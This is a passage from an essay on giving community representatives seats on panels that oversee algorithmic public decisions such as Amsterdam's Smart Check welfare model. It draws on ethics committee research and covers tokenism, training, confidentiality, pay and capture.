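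Some of the most useful questions went beyond Smart Check. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to social assistance but hadn't applied. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs and the amount of paperwork recipients must submit. A panel that only sees flagged applications would never discuss these issues. Elected councillors had little chance to discuss them either. Elisabeth IJmker, who sat on the city council, felt that the council was "being informed" about the project rather than asked to approve it. Green's institutional oversight would have required the council's approval.

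### Acceptance and the right to a say

The most practical argument for a community seat is that affected people know things the other members don't. Richard's contribution and the council's objection to using applicants' age both support this, though neither concerned an error in an individual decision. Another argument is that people will accept decisions more readily if someone like them took part. The available evidence on acceptance is mostly about whether people prefer to have any human involved, which is a simpler question.

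In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals as a case study. In interviews, they first asked 21 people who let properties to tourists what mattered to them about who or what made the decision. Then 223 people read a scenario in which a city used either software alone or a person working with software. The scenarios also varied in whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

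Participants rated the combination of a person and software as more able and more benevolent than software alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw the combination as having more integrity. People who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker tended to find the process fairer. The kind of software and the source of its data made no clear difference on their own.

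Earlier studies were less encouraging. Two found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and human supervision of the software, whether the human supervised every case or only those in which the software's output was uncertain. A third found that having a human weigh the software's advice could make the procedure seem fairer for simple tasks. For complex tasks, people preferred this arrangement only when they could compare it directly with a human deciding alone.

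The study by Yurrita and colleagues didn't compare a single official with a panel, so it can't show whether a community representative would make people more willing to accept a decision. Participants rated a process more highly when it included a human, although they had no evidence that the human corrected any mistakes. Their view of the policy also seems to have affected how fair they found the process, so people who dislike restrictions on holiday lets may think a panel unfair however well it works.

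Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban hold that people who live under a system's decisions have a right to help oversee it. This argument doesn't depend on whether community representatives increase acceptance or catch errors, so someone who agrees with it would keep their seat even if it had no effect on how many errors the panel caught. They would still need to decide how much power the seat carries, because the right is worth little if officials can ignore what representatives say.

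### Token seats and divided communities

An institution can appoint a community representative mainly to show that it has one. On an ethics committee, that person may be left to correct the consent form while the scientists discuss everything else. Appointing two or more representatives makes this tokenism harder and would also keep each of them from being a lone dissenter. Sommers put two Black jurors on each of his mixed juries for the latter reason.

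CARE-Q (2025) describes the University of Utah's Panel C, an ethics panel of community members who are neither scientists nor affiliated with the university. Members of such a panel don't have to defer to a scientist sitting with them, but they also don't deliberate with the experts they may need to persuade. Amsterdam's Participation Council was also a separate body, and the city accepted its smaller suggestions but rejected its main one. A representative who sits on the deciding panel has less support but can vote on the decision.

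If the body is only advisory, officials should have to publish a reply to each recommendation, as Meta must do for its Oversight Board. They could still reject a recommendation, but they would have to give reasons that elected councillors and journalists could examine. In Amsterdam, such a reply could have explained why the city thought the check was proportionate when so few applications were fraudulent.

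Extra seats don't entirely solve the problem of one person representing many. A community may be divided, and its most prominent members may not speak for the rest. Benefit recipients include disabled people, single parents and people who have just lost a job, and software can make different mistakes about each group. Representatives can partly make up for this if they are in touch with other members of their community. Van der Vliet helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s, so she could draw on more than her own experience. But people who lead organisations have positions to defend, and an individual recipient may be more willing to judge each case on its merits. A panel with several seats could include both.

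### Technical barriers and private files

Members without scientific training often struggle to understand research plans, and they are aware of it. In Sengupta and Lo's survey, 78 per cent wanted more education for the role. Yet most community members on the committees Klitzman studied received little or no orientation, and one interviewee was told, "Just do what everyone else is doing". A few well-funded institutions did better. One, with 220 committee members, employed someone full-time to recruit, train and retain them. Relias Media reports that experienced community members at the University of Southern California mentor new ones.

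The Participation Council suggests that the barrier is lower when developers explain their work properly. The developers had chosen a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to trace to particular characteristics, and they told the council what those characteristics were. People with no training in statistics could then say which ones they thought unfair. Both they and the officials who had to use the model would have had much more trouble with one that nobody could explain.

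Training can weaken the outsider's point of view that community representatives are there to provide. After years of reading research plans, a lay member may find a confusing consent form clear. In a British study in the review by Tumilty and colleagues, some committee members couldn't say whether they counted as lay or expert. It would make sense to teach representatives how the software works and what powers they have, but not how to judge the forms and letters.

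Officials may also object that community members shouldn't see confidential files. This is a serious concern for case review, because a child protection record contains details that a family wouldn't want a neighbour to read. But the UK benefit tribunal already lets its disability member see claimants' medical evidence, and the recordings by Lidz and colleagues suggest that community members pay more attention to confidentiality than other members do. A representative who knows the family can step aside, as a social worker should. The objection is much weaker for system review, because a panel can examine a model's variables and error rates without reading anyone's file.

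### Pay, selection and capture

Representatives can also gradually adopt the institution's point of view. One of Klitzman's interviewees praised clergy on his committee who told their congregations about its studies and helped recruit participants. Klitzman objects that this isn't what the rules intend and could create a conflict of interest, since a person who promotes a study is badly placed to question it. Long service may add to the risk. The members in Sengupta and Lo's survey had served an average of 8.4 years, although Klitzman suspects many others leave early because they feel unprepared or overwhelmed.

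Pay affects who can afford to serve. A meeting can last three or four hours, according to *Expert tips for retaining community members* (2014). Lay members of the UK's NHS committees are volunteers, and retired professionals can give that time more easily than single parents on benefits, which may help explain why so many lay members have advanced degrees. Some US committees pay their community members or cover their parking, even though they don't pay anyone else.

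Payment can make members reluctant to upset the institution, particularly if a manager can decide not to renew them. Fixed terms and a budget that the reviewed department doesn't control would reduce that pressure, but if terms are too short, members may have to leave just as they have learned enough to challenge the experts. Many ethics committees recruit by word of mouth. Advertising the seat and letting someone outside the department choose among the applicants would also help, because an agency that picks its own critics will be tempted to choose agreeable ones.
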